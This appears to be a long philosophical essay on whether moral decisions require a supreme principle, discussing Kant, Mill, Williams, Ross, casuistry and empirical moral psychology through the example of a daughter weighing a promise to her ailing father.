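Hill (2007), in *Moral Construction as a Task*, calls principles of this sort "intermediate-level". They are the Kantian form of mid-level principles and cover recurring matters such as lying, theft and aid to the needy. To find them, Hill draws on Kant's idea of a community of rational people who make the moral laws they live under. He assumes that these lawmakers are committed to human dignity and asks which rules they would have most reason to endorse, given the facts of human life and of the place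 where the rules will apply. People consider particular cases only after settling these rules.

Lawmakers of this kind could probably agree on a rule about promises to parents that allowed for the parent's illness and the grandchildren's welfare. It is less clear whether they would all agree on the same rule. Hill admits that their basic values have yet to be stated precisely. He also raises the possibility that his arguments are circular, because he gives the lawmakers moral values at the start.

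Barbara Herman, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), places the important part of moral judgment before any test is applied. A person has to describe what he proposes to do before he can test his maxim, and his description can leave out whatever makes the act wrong. A borrower who had never learned that deceit matters might describe his plan as getting money by saying some words to a banker. Herman's answer is that people grow up with "rules of moral salience", which pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention, such as that someone will suffer or that a statement is false, but don't prescribe what to do. A decent person therefore notices what is at stake before running any test, and usually doesn't need to run one. She needs the Categorical Imperative when she has a reason to do something that she has learned, through these rules, to see as a problem.

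People do seem to deliberate this way. The daughter did not need a test to notice that her father can no longer release her from her promise. But a community can also teach its children to overlook things, as slaveholding societies did, and a person who fails to notice a wrong will leave it out of her maxim. Herman thinks that respect for persons as ends gives people grounds for correcting such rules, so someone still has to consult the principle. Some philosophers doubt that perceptive people need rules at all. Tsu, for example, argues that rules play no essential part in seeing that an act is cruel or unfair.

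Hare thought that a clear-headed Kantian could adopt his two levels of moral thinking unchanged, by choosing the maxims that bring people closest to what an archangel would do if he applied the Categorical Imperative directly. I doubt that Kant himself could accept the two levels unchanged.

The Principle of Utility assesses an act's consequences, which are separate from the agent's thinking, so a utilitarian can approve of Juan's character and condemn his act. The Categorical Imperative assesses the agent's maxim, which is part of that thinking. A Kantian can let people stop testing their maxims, but cannot recommend a character that would lead someone to act on a maxim they know fails the test.

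### Keeping the principle secret

If people behave best when they believe that lying is wrong in itself, a utilitarian seems to have a reason not to tell them otherwise. Sidgwick accepted this in *The Methods of Ethics*. He wrote that an act may be right if done in secret and wrong if done openly, and that it may be right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. Because he saw that this opinion would do harm if it spread, he concluded that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric", though he thought a society made up entirely of enlightened utilitarians would not need such secrecy.

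The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it suits an elite that manages everyone else by a theory it does not trust them to know. The people being managed cannot challenge the reasons for their rules because they never learn what those reasons are.

Railton replies that secrecy would not make the principle false. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity terribly unless people reason as Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase their own theory from human memory, but the theory would still correctly explain why they should. He argues that insisting we must always be able to teach a true morality openly exempts teaching from the assessment by consequences that applies to every other act. This answers someone who thinks that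 secrecy alone refutes the principle, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks that morality consists of rules people can justify to one another. Railton grants that the question deserves a fuller discussion than he gives it.

Other utilitarians deny that they need secrecy. Mill published *Utilitarianism* in a magazine, and he thought an intelligent person should know that the rules are justified by the harm that breaking them generally does. Hare said he was not dividing people into archangels and proles, because each person plays both parts at different times.

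Williams thought that this only moved the problem into one person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that he saw no coherent way to live by one's commitments while also viewing them from outside as means to good results. Someone who knows that his horror of lying is merely useful may find it easy to put aside when a lie would be convenient. Hare answered that a commander in battle can simultaneously think about tactics, the overall aim of victory and the principles of his training. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this example fits rules of thumb best, and Hare had said that moral principles are not rules of thumb, because a decent person feels bad about breaking them even when he is right to.

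Hare is probably right that people can do this to some extent. A recovering alcoholic may know that one glass at a wedding would probably do little harm, understand exactly why he has a rule against it, and still refuse without hesitation. But he does not have to believe that drinking is wrong in itself, as most people feel betraying a friend is. So whether utilitarians need secrecy depends on how many moral rules people would still follow if everyone understood them the way he understands his. Kantians have much less to worry about here, since Kant thought everyone already had the principle.

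### Choosing the rules

Even if everyone may know the principle, someone has to use it to find out which rules are good. Hare accepts this, saying that people have to select the rules by critical thinking, and that those who cannot do this themselves must rely on others they trust to do it. The difficulty of knowing what the Principle of Utility requires may therefore arise again in choosing the rules.

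Utilitarians reply that rules are easier to judge than single acts, and Hare gives the example of seat belts. Suppose that belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 per cent, perhaps because they trap an unconscious driver in a burning car. A driver doesn't know which sort of collision he will have, but he can look up the figures at home and wear the belt every time.

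Few moral rules can be assessed with figures like these. Hare also discusses fidelity in marriage. He complains that novelists such as D. H. Lawrence turn readers against it by vividly describing unhappy marriages without asking how common they are. The complaint is fair, but nobody has statistics comparing a society that accepts the traditional rule with an otherwise similar one that accepts a looser rule. Hare says he has an opinion about which rule a more rational calculation would favour, but does not state it.

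Mill would point to the long experience behind existing rules. That experience gives the rules some support, especially those no society could do without, such as the rule against murder. But prejudice can also preserve a rule for centuries, as it did the law that Bentham attacked in his essay on sex between men. Mill insisted that people still had much to learn about the effects of their actions, and that philosophers could easily improve the accepted rules on many subjects. G. E. Moore was more cautious and thought that individuals should keep to rules that are generally useful and generally observed, but even following that advice requires somebody to know which rules are useful.

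In the health service, where the figures are unusually good, NICE's committees use its standard range as a secondary principle, so they do not have to ask which decision would produce the most welfare in the world. But someone had to set the range, and some experts think the government set it far too high. Railton says that it is an empirical question, "though not an easy one", which methods of deciding do the most good. Here, people who agree about the aim can still disagree about the right figure by a factor of two.

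Defenders of this view can therefore accept that people rarely settle practical questions by applying a supreme principle. Mill would have expected this, and he would not have counted it against the Principle of Utility, just as he would not have counted a sailor's reliance on tables against astronomy. But the principle then settles few questions directly. People apply it when they choose rules, usually with poor evidence, and when rules conflict, often under pressure and with something to gain. The daughter faces such a conflict, and she still has to find some way to resolve it.

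## The case for deciding without a supreme principle

Mill would have the daughter settle her conflict of duties by the Principle of Utility, but many philosophers think she can manage without a supreme principle. Some hold anti-theory, the view that ethics neither needs nor can have a systematic theory with authority over particular judgments. Others allow that a theory may be true but deny that people reach good answers by applying it. Many people who work in hospitals, courts and government commissions take no position on either issue and use methods that don't involve a supreme principle. These positions are independent, so a utilitarian could consistently think that hospitals do more good when nobody there tries to apply utilitarianism.

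### Williams and the authority of theory

Bernard Williams made the best-known case for anti-theory in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He distinguished thin concepts, such as "right" and "ought", from thick ones, such as "coward", "lie", "brutality" and "gratitude". A thick concept describes and evaluates at once. If someone says that a nurse treated a patient brutally, other people can check whether the word fits what she did, and if it does, they have a reason to stop her. They have much less to check if they are told only that she acted wrongly.

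Theorists usually try to explain many moral ideas by a few, partly because they suspect that some of the ideas are prejudices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Williams, he thought that people now have too few ethical ideas and should keep as many as they can. The daughter's worries suggest why. She is afraid that moving her father would be both ungrateful and a betrayal, and she knows that exhaustion has started to make her unkind to him. If she converted these worries into amounts of welfare, she would lose track of who trusted whom with what.

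Williams's most famous example concerns a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said the wife might hope that her husband's whole motive for saving her would be that she is his wife. If he also had to think that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, he would have "one thought too many".

Utilitarians who separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure reply that the man needn't think about any principle while he is in the water. That addresses what he is thinking, but Williams was also making a point about justification. He thought the man's real reason was the place his wife has in his life, and that a general permission adds nothing to it. This is convincing about the rescue but less helpful to the daughter, because she loves both her father and her children, and love gives her reasons on both sides.

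Williams also asked of any moral theory, "by what right does it legislate to the moral sentiments?" The encyclopedia entry illustrates the problem with a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat. He saves as many lives as anyone could have, and acts without malice or unfairness, so a utilitarian and a Kantian may both approve. Afterwards his memories torment him. A strict theorist would apparently have to tell him that his anguish is irrational because he did what morality required, which seems a terrible thing to say. Williams thought an obligation can be real even when another outweighs it. If so, the daughter may have good reason to feel she has failed someone, whatever she does.

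Brad Hooker's account of what a moral theory is for suggests where such a theory could get its authority. Hooker is a rule-consequentialist, who judges acts by the rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that a moral theory should fit the convictions people hold after careful reflection, explain those convictions by some fundamental principle, and help where people are unsure or disagree. Such a theory gets its authority from judgments people already trust, so it doesn't need a separate right to tell them what to do. For the same reason, though, it will be hard to use the theory to overrule a judgment that people hold very firmly.

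Williams also had a more general argument, in the tradition of David Hume. He held that people have a reason to do something only if they could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates them. If so, it is hard to see how a theory could give everyone the same reasons, whatever they care about. Cullity replied to an argument of this kind in a 1997 essay, although he called it powerful. Even if Williams was right about reasons, his argument is weaker against a theory that organises concerns most people already have, such as concern about other people's suffering.

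### Baier's mosaic and Chappell's Master Factor

Annette Baier compared a theory with a supreme principle to a vault that depends on its keystone. She preferred to think of moral understanding as a mosaic, which people put together piece by piece, close to the ground. In *Theory and Reflective Practices* (1985), she complained that ethics courses present rival theories side by side, as comparative religion courses present faiths, and that students usually come away believing none of them. In *Why can’t a man be more like a woman*, a review of her work in the London Review of Books, Richard Rorty wrote that many American moral philosophers see themselves as judges administering "the Moral Law", reinterpreting principles and practices until everything is consistent.

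Baier started from custom. The reference article *Baier, Annette (1929–)* describes her view that a community should examine its inherited beliefs and practices together, keep those that survive and abandon the rest. It also describes her interest in dependency. Everyone begins life dependent on others, and age or illness can make someone dependent again. A morality designed for independent adults making agreements fits the daughter's situation badly, since her father can no longer agree to anything.

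Baier also thought that modern theories neglect the emotions. Philosophy Now's *Whats New in Ethics part 1* attributes the same complaint to Nussbaum, even though she defends theory. In Bentham's calculation, the daughter's guilt is one more pain to subtract, but she can also learn from it. She may feel guilty about the promise, or she may feel guilty because she secretly wants her father gone, in which case she may need to examine her motives before she decides.

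Sophie Grace Chappell objects to the search for a single "Master Factor", whether utility, universalisability or virtue, that is supposed to explain all of ethics. She suspects that theorists are imitating science badly, because good scientists respect their data even when the data are messy. In her view, a theorist who argues, as Singer has, that killing a newborn baby is sometimes acceptable ignores the data of moral perception. She adds that love is central to how people decide but marginal in most theories. She therefore thinks philosophers should study what she calls an ethical outlook, the whole view of life from which a person acts.

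The comparison with science also gives a reason to doubt some moral perceptions. Scientists throw out readings when they have reason to think an instrument is faulty, and moral perception has often been faulty. Bentham's contemporaries were as certain that sex between men was abominable as most people now are that killing babies is. So Chappell, like everyone else who starts from custom or perception, needs a way to tell when a strong moral reaction deserves respect.

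### The charge of conservatism

In *The Power of Example*, O'Neill (1986) raised this difficulty against philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein. One of them, Peter Winch, held that all we can do is look at particular examples and see "what we do want to say about them". O'Neill replied that this works only if "we" already agree. She asked whether outsiders share enough with traditional Sicilians to discuss when a revenge killing is required. If they do not, the outsiders can only try to convert the Sicilians, and the method gives no reason why the Sicilians should not try to convert them instead. Among people who do agree, the method tends to confirm whatever they already think.

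She also noticed that these philosophers took most of their examples from novels, which hide disagreement. No sensible reader of *Crime and Punishment* suggests that Raskolnikov's victim survived his attack and somebody else killed her. In life, people dispute both the facts and how to describe them all the time. And a reader only has to judge Raskolnikov, while somebody who knew him would have to decide whether to turn him in.

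Thick concepts raise a similar problem. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, notes that racists have thick concepts too, so people need reasons for using one set of concepts and not another. He thinks general principles can supply some of these reasons. For example, he explains the duty to keep a promise by asking which principles about creating expectations in other people nobody could reasonably reject. Such principles would allow a promisor to withdraw if keeping the promise turns out to impose burdens that she could not have foreseen and that vastly outweigh the other person's interest in it. The daughter could appeal to this exception, since she probably did not foresee the harm to her children. But her father's interest in staying at home is large, so it is not obvious that the harm vastly outweighs it.

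Scanlon's account is itself a moral theory, but he agrees with much of what Williams says. He accepts that nobody can assess all their values from outside, and he doubts that every thick concept can be reduced to right and wrong. For example, some people keep their word because breaking it would be dishonourable, and that reason may have little to do with what they owe anyone.

Williams left room for criticism of tradition. As Cueni and Queloz explain in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, he thought that critics of racism and sexism should look more closely at the particular practice rather than look for a more general principle. They should ask whose interests a discriminatory hiring policy serves, and whether the employer would believe his own reasons if he had nothing to gain from them. Much social criticism works this way, and it works best when its audience already holds some commitment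 that the practice violates. In his essay on sex between men, however, Bentham had to persuade people of a general claim, that an act which harms nobody should not be a crime, though this claim is much narrower than the Principle of Utility.

### Where the demand for theory comes from

Cueni and Queloz do not think that the wish for a theory is simply a mistake. They try to explain it by the practical needs that produce it, in roughly these steps:

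1. People with different values get in one another's way, and they need some peaceful method of settling conflicts.
2. Somebody has to enforce the settlements, and those on the losing side will resent this as mere force unless they see the decisions as legitimate.
3. In a small community, people may trust a decision because they know the person who made it. In a large modern society they can't know her, and fewer of them will accept that she has authority from God.
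4. They therefore need to be able to check that her decisions are reasonable and impartial, which is easier if she states her principles and applies them consistently.

How much theory people need to justify decisions depends on who has to justify them, for which cases and to whom. The most extreme demand is that everyone be able to decide any conceivable case, consistently with every other, in terms that make sense to anyone. Only something like utilitarianism or Kant's theory could meet that demand. The steps above support a much weaker one, that public officials decide the cases that actually come up, consistently with past ones, in terms that make sense to their own community.

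Cueni and Queloz argue that even the United States Supreme Court does not face the extreme demand. The Court hears only real disputes that have passed several procedural hurdles, tries to settle as few future cases as it can, and answers to the citizens of one country. NICE does not face the extreme demand either. It publishes its standard range because patients who lose a treatment have never met the committee, but nobody expects the range to settle whether the daughter should keep her promise.

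Cueni and Queloz agree with Nussbaum that some explicit principles help private people to resist bad theories and correct for their own selfishness, but they deny that people need a full theory for this. People can see that a commitment to avoiding unnecessary suffering conflicts with industrial meat production without settling what makes acts right. They also think that private people lose something by making everything explicit. Williams believed that a worthwhile life requires people to "feel more than they can say", and someone who had to justify every attachment by stated principles would be less able to do that.

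Private and public decisions are not sharply separated, however. If a court has appointed the daughter as her father's guardian, she may have to explain her decision to officials who have never met her. Even if it hasn't, her brother may want to know why she is spending the family's money on a care home. In either case she will owe better reasons than "it felt right," but she can give them without appealing to a moral theory.

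### Objections to applying ethics

A person can reject the application model without rejecting moral theory. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan attacked the model in *Ethical Engineers Need Not Apply* (1980). He thought that philosophers misrepresent both theory and practice when they use a moral theory the way an engineer uses the laws of physics, combining them with the measurements of a site to calculate how thick a beam must be.

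One problem with applying a principle is that somebody must first decide what the case is. O'Neill criticised writers on practical ethics for accepting the descriptions that doctors, lawyers and administrators gave them. Suppose a hospital asks a philosopher which of two patients should get the last bed in intensive care. A philosopher who only deduces an answer won't ask why the hospital has so few beds, or whether both patients want intensive care.

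Caplan also distrusts the verdicts of moral theories. In MIT Technology Review's *The power of bioethics* (2006), he said that Singer rigorously applies his utilitarianism, even to whether researchers should experiment on animals or on severely disabled children, and added, "I'm not willing to trust any theory that far." Singer's own argument was mainly a test of consistency, aimed at people who would experiment on an animal but never on a child with similar abilities. Yet Caplan said in the same interview that he asks about the benefits and costs of a policy. He evidently cares a great deal about consequences but does not use a theory about them to decide.

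In *Does Applied Ethics Rest on a Mistake?* (*The Monist*, *Ethics and the Modern World*, 1984), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that if people settled cases by applying moral rules, those who disagreed about the rules should also disagree about the cases. Yet they often agree about the cases. People with incompatible views about the basis of morality may, for example, agree on what a doctor should tell a dying patient. MacIntyre concluded that they cannot be reaching their answers by applying the rules they disagree about.

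The argument is clever, but it needs cases where the rival principles give different verdicts. A Kantian and a utilitarian will both condemn the borrower's lying promise, so their agreement doesn't show how they reached it. The best evidence for MacIntyre would be agreement among people whose theories should lead them to disagree. The usual example is Stephen Toulmin's report of a US national commission on research ethics. Even there, the members may have been applying more specific rules that they all shared.

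Richard Norman has asked what applied ethics applies, and to what. He argues that a theory such as utilitarianism cannot override our intuitive moral perceptions, because we cannot be radically mistaken about the kinds of consideration that count as reasons. Nobody could discover that a child's distress had never been a reason for anything. Philosophers can help by setting out these kinds of consideration clearly. But people can still be badly wrong about how much a consideration weighs. The daughter knows that her promise and her children both matter, and her problem is how much weight to give each.

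Some defenders of theory have reached similar conclusions after trying to apply one. Norman Daniels spent decades extending John Rawls's theory of justice to health care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bioethics, he first hoped the theory would guide decisions about rationing, but he now accepts that it is not fine-grained enough and that fair public deliberation must settle what it leaves open. His change of mind counts for more than the doubts of people who never liked the theory, because he had good reason to want it to work.

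### Ross's duties and the four principles

Without a supreme principle, the daughter still needs a way to think about her decision. W. D. Ross offered one in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that there are several basic duties, none of which derives from the others. They include keeping promises, making up for one's own wrongs, repaying kindness, distributing goods fairly, helping others, improving oneself and not harming anyone. Ross called them prima facie duties, meaning that each makes an act one's duty unless a weightier duty conflicts with it.

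Ross used a numerical example to argue that promises matter for more than their consequences. Suppose that keeping a promise to one person would do that person 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would do someone else 1,001. Everything else is equal, and the figures already include any damage to trust. The Principle of Utility requires you to break the promise for one extra unit of good. Ross thought that hardly anyone would accept this on reflection. He agreed that a much greater difference could justify breaking the promise, but he gave no figure for how much greater.

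On Ross's account, the daughter owes her father fidelity and gratitude, and she owes it to her children not to harm them. Ross gave no general ranking of these duties. He thought people could be certain that each counts but never certain which is weightier in a particular case. Sidgwick would say that this leaves no way to settle the dispute. Ross could answer that if there is no common scale, inventing one does not help. Williams objected instead that Ross made too much of duty, because treating gratitude as something owed distorts it.

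The most widely used method in medical ethics has a similar structure. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four mid-level principles: respect for autonomy, not causing harm, doing good, and justice. They claim people can accept these whatever their moral theory or religion. The principles are too general to settle much by themselves, so users have to work out what each one requires in a particular case and weigh them against each other.

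Specifying a principle means narrowing it by adding details about who, when and how. "Respect autonomy" might become "follow the wishes a person stated about his care before he lost the ability to decide". In the mid-1980s, the US Justice Department tried to apply a rule against discrimination to the treatment of severely ill newborn babies. Many doctors and bioethicists thought that a principle designed for jobs, schools and housing was too crude for decisions about ending treatment, and they tried to develop a version that considered how ill a baby was. They did this without first agreeing on a theory of what makes discrimination wrong.

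When specified principles still conflict, people have to balance them. Beauchamp and Childress set conditions to keep this from being arbitrary. Someone who overrides a principle needs a better reason for acting on the other one, a realistic chance of achieving her aim, and no acceptable alternative. She should also infringe the principle as little as she can and try to limit the damage. These conditions are useful to the daughter because they imply that she should look for help at home before she breaks her promise and, if she does break it, choose a care home close enough to visit often. But the conditions don't specify how much harm to her children is too much.

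A more radical view is that principles of this kind are unreliable even as general guides. Jonathan Dancy argues that a feature which counts against one act may count in favour of another. If a murderer comes to the door looking for someone you are hiding, both Dancy and Ross would lie to him. Ross would say that the lie is slightly bad but far outweighed by something else, while Dancy can say that there is nothing bad about it at all. Dancy's view is less helpful when people disagree, because someone who can say only that all the facts add up to a certain answer gives the other side very little to discuss.

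### Casuistry and the care home

Casuistry is the practice of deciding a hard case by comparing it with clearer ones. Catholic theologians developed it to deal with difficult questions of conscience, and Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They thought that people are more certain about some particular cases than about any theory. The daughter could proceed as follows:

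1. List the facts that might matter, including who would suffer, how much and for how long.
2. Find a clear case in which someone should keep a similar promise, and another in which someone should break it.
3. Work out which of them her own case resembles more, and in what respects.
4. Decide accordingly, with more confidence the closer the match.

In the first clear case, a son wants to move his frail but lucid mother into a home so that he can use her room as a study. In the second, a man's father has twice set the kitchen on fire and needs nursing day and night. Some of the table's details about the daughter are assumptions that she would have to check.

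| | Son who wants a study | The daughter | Man with the kitchen fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the move | Convenience | Exhaustion and harm to her children | Danger to everyone's life |
| Can the parent release the child from the promise? | Yes, but she refuses | No | No |
| Help at home | Affordable and sufficient | Not yet properly tried | Tried, and not enough |

Her reason for the move is much closer to the second man's than to the son's. The last row counts the other way, because she has not yet found out whether paid help or regular breaks would be enough. So the comparison suggests that she should try them for a fixed period, perhaps two months, and move her father if her children are still suffering afterwards. She reached this definite answer without asking what makes acts right in general. Someone who thought the children had already suffered too much could object to the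 delay, and the two of them could then argue about that specific question.

Jonsen and Toulmin disagreed about what principles contribute to this. Toulmin thought they only remind people of what mattered in earlier decisions. Jonsen thought they also justify the answer, because a case is clear when some principle obviously applies to it. Jonsen is probably right, since any two cases are alike in countless ways. The daughter and the son with the study may both have brown hair, but nobody thinks this matters. She chose the rows of the table using general ideas about harm and about what releases people from promises.

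O'Neill made the same point about examples of every kind. An example has to be an example of something, and we need some principle to tell which of its features should carry over to a new case. She applied this even to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French. Sartre told it to show that principles cannot make our decisions for us, but readers see a dilemma only because they already accept that devotion to a parent and public duty both matter.

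O'Neill also warned that describing a case well does not decide it. She imagined someone coming to see a compliant, overburdened family member as living in something like slavery. The daughter would be shocked to see herself that way, and the description might well be accurate, but she would still have to decide whether to move her father, hire a nurse or make her brother do his share.

### Agreement without a shared theory

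Most hard decisions involve several people, who may never agree on a theory. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks they seldom have to. His *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) describes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people accept the same result, and usually some modest reason for it, while disagreeing or remaining unsure about anything deeper. For example, some people support laws to protect endangered species because they believe in duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might one day provide a medicine. They can pass such a law without deciding who is right.

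The United States Sentencing Commission had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people wanted its seven members to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted punishments that would deter crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in sentences to differences in crime. The commission gave up on both ideas and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had given in the past, explaining where it departed from them.

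Sunstein sees several advantages in this way of working. Busy people can do it, and it lets them live together without attacking one another's deepest beliefs. People who lose a case lose only that case, because the court has not declared their whole view of life mistaken. It also leaves room for people to change their minds later. But he admits that an agreement can be unjust. If the average past sentence reflected ignorance or prejudice, the sentencing guidelines preserved it. He adds that officials might all agree that a ban on same-sex marriage is like a ban on marriage between uncles and nieces, and all be wrong.

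The method could suit the daughter's family well. Her brother may think their father's wishes are sacred, her husband may care mostly about the children, and a social worker may be thinking of the law. They could still all accept a two-month trial of paid help. If the trial fails, though, they may find that they agreed to it only because each expected a different result.

### Does theory come back in unnoticed?

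Defenders of theory reply that people who use any of these methods rely on theory without noticing. Someone who accepts a principle against causing harm still has to decide whom it protects. She can't use it to judge whether she may buy factory-farmed chicken until she knows whether it covers chickens, and she may settle that by using a theory about what gives a creature moral status. When two principles conflict and she argues for preferring one, her argument may also come from a theory.

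The same can happen with analogies. A utilitarian comparing two cases will look mainly at their consequences, while a Kantian will look at what the people involved were trying to do, and both may be unaware that a theory has guided their choice. People also borrow fragments of theories. Writers on medical ethics often quote Kant's formula of humanity, or Mill's principle that society may restrict someone's freedom only to prevent harm to others, as if it needed no support. But Kant and Mill argued for these claims, and without their arguments it is unclear what counts as harm or as using someone "merely as a means".

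This is a fair criticism of a lot of writing in practical ethics, and a serious problem for anyone who claims to use no general ideas at all, as Toulmin nearly does. It is a much weaker objection to Ross or to Beauchamp and Childress, who openly rely on general principles and deny only that they all derive from a single one.

Not every moral argument needs a theory behind it. A person can show that someone's position is inconsistent, or that it leads to a conclusion he would hate, without having a theory herself. People who need a general premise can often find one that several theories support. If the daughter's brother asks why it matters that their father can no longer release her from the promise, she can say that he relied on her word and can't now protect himself. A utilitarian would add that people benefit from being able to rely on promises, and a Kantian would add that breaking the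 promise would fail to respect him. She can leave that disagreement to them unless resolving it would change what she ought to do.

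## How ordinary people decide moral questions

If people rely on a moral principle without noticing, as Kant and Bentham both believed, their judgments about cases should reflect it. Psychologists can partly test this by changing one detail of a case to see whether people's verdicts change, or by asking people for their reasons and checking whether those reasons account for the verdicts.

### The questions people face

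The moral questions that people bring up themselves are mostly small and involve someone they know. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 369,161 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they have done, or occasionally plan to do, and other users say whether they are in the wrong. The researchers identified 29 types of dilemma in a sample of posts, paid people to sort about 5,000 posts into these types, and trained a language model to sort the rest. A post could belong to several types.

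In 44% of posts, the writer may have done something that a partner, relative or friend disapproved of, and in 24% the writer may have failed to do something that one of them expected. Overreacting to someone's behaviour (36%) and hurting someone by accident (23%) were also common. Broken promises came up in 9%. Readers condemned cheating and lying more often than deliberate harm, and were most lenient towards people who had failed to do what someone close to them wanted.

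Reddit's users are young, and they choose what to post. The researchers therefore also asked 510 American adults, selected to match the census, about an experience that had made them worry about being in the wrong. The frequencies of the types were similar in the two groups (a correlation of 0.73), although accidental harm was the most common type among the surveyed adults.

These figures show what people worry about, but not how they reach an answer. None of the 29 types concerns total welfare or whether everyone could act on the same maxim. But the researchers were classifying what the writer might have done wrong, and a utilitarian or a Kantian could explain why most of these things are wrong. Most of the writers were also asking for a judgment on a decision they had already made.

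People also forget minor events, or post only the ones that make a good story. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues reduced this problem in *Morality in Everyday Life* (2014) by messaging 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada five times a day for three days to ask about moral or immoral acts they had done, experienced, seen or heard about in the past hour. People reported such an act in about 29% of their replies. So moral matters come up often, but a brief reply on a phone gives little evidence of what led anyone to act.

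### Julie and Mark

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that most moral judgments come from quick intuitions, and that people then use reasoning mainly to defend them. His best-known evidence comes from Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, who interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia. In one story, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister of college age, have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer challenged whatever reasons students gave for condemning them. Only 20% of the students approved at the start and 32% at the end. The others held to their verdict, and many admitted that they could not explain it. (The researchers expected more ordinary reasoning about another of their stories, in which a man steals to save his wife's life, according to *The causal cognition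 of wrong doing*.)

A utilitarian who accepted the story of Julie and Mark, siblings who have sex without harming anyone, would have had to approve of what they did. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students interviewed earlier had never accepted the story. They asked 24 students how believable it was that the sex would not damage the siblings' relationship, and the average rating was 25 out of 100. They then repeated the interview with 28 other students. Of these, 21 condemned the siblings, and none changed their minds after hearing the counterarguments. Fifteen chose a statement saying that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 doubted that nobody would suffer. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most said they had felt pressed to argue as if the story were true.

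In their last study, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over six weeks. Only 14 believed both that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had condemned the siblings, and after an interview only one still condemned them and could not resolve the inconsistency.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reply in *Just wrong?* that these criteria wrongly exclude many people who really are dumbfounded. Using criteria they consider more accurate, they still found people who stuck to a judgment while admitting they had no reason for it, though perhaps fewer than Haidt's work suggested.

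Royzman's results make the students look more reasonable but don't fit the application model much better. The students' reasons were that someone would get hurt or that incest is wrong, and neither is a supreme principle. One result does resemble Mill's account of secondary principles. Some students in the last study thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. When the researchers asked for a further reason, 71% of them appealed to bad consequences more generally. But they gave this reason only when asked, so it may not have influenced their judgment of Julie and Mark.

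### Principles that people follow but cannot state

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) compared people's reasons with their judgments more directly. Visitors to a website rated acts in 32 stories on a seven-point scale from forbidden to obligatory. Most of the stories formed pairs that differed in only one respect. When someone rated the two stories in a pair differently, the researchers asked why. They analysed judgments from 332 people, a quarter of whom had studied some moral philosophy.

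| What people judged worse | Reasons that accounted for the judgment | Reasons that denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm, compared with letting it happen | 81% | 2% |
| Harming someone by touching them, compared with harming them without contact | 60% | 13% |
| Harming someone as a means, compared with harming them as a side effect | 32% | 17% |

In one pair of stories, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. One man pulls a lever that drops someone in front of it, so that the body will slow the boxcar down. Another man pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops someone in its path. One person dies and five live in both stories, but people judged the first man's act to be worse. Few could say why, and some people asked to explain judgments of this kind said they must have pressed the wrong button. The differences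 between average ratings were also small, at less than one point in 15 of the 18 pairs.

People's judgments may fit a moral principle that they don't hold, even unconsciously. Most people followed the distinction between harming someone as a means and harming them as a side effect without being able to state it. This distinction is close to Kant's formula of humanity, but Cushman and Young (2011) found that it also affects how people think about non-moral matters, and that this seems to explain its effect on their moral judgments. For example, people may condemn the first man more because they see the death as more intentional.

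Most people could explain why they judged acts more harshly than omissions. But they may have worked out the explanation only when asked, and Cushman and colleagues say their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at proving it. Being asked to explain their judgments made some people reconsider. One person who had judged pushing a man worse than pulling a line wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive".

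### One life against five

Joshua Greene's dual-process theory gives utilitarian thinking a larger role. According to Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025), the theory holds that a fast, largely emotional process leads people to judgments that fit theories of duty such as Kant's, while slower deliberation leads to judgments that fit consequentialism. The first evidence came from brain scans. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and colleagues gave 60 dilemmas to two groups of nine people. Brain areas linked to emotion were more active when people considered pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley than when they considered diverting it towards another man.

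People who approved of acts like the push also took longer to answer, but other researchers later found that this result came from a few unusual dilemmas. In 2008, Greene and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which 82 people judged dilemmas while watching for a particular digit in a stream of numbers. The extra task slowed "utilitarian" answers by about three-quarters of a second but not the others. However, people gave utilitarian answers just as often with the task as without it, which counts against the idea that such answers depend on deliberation.

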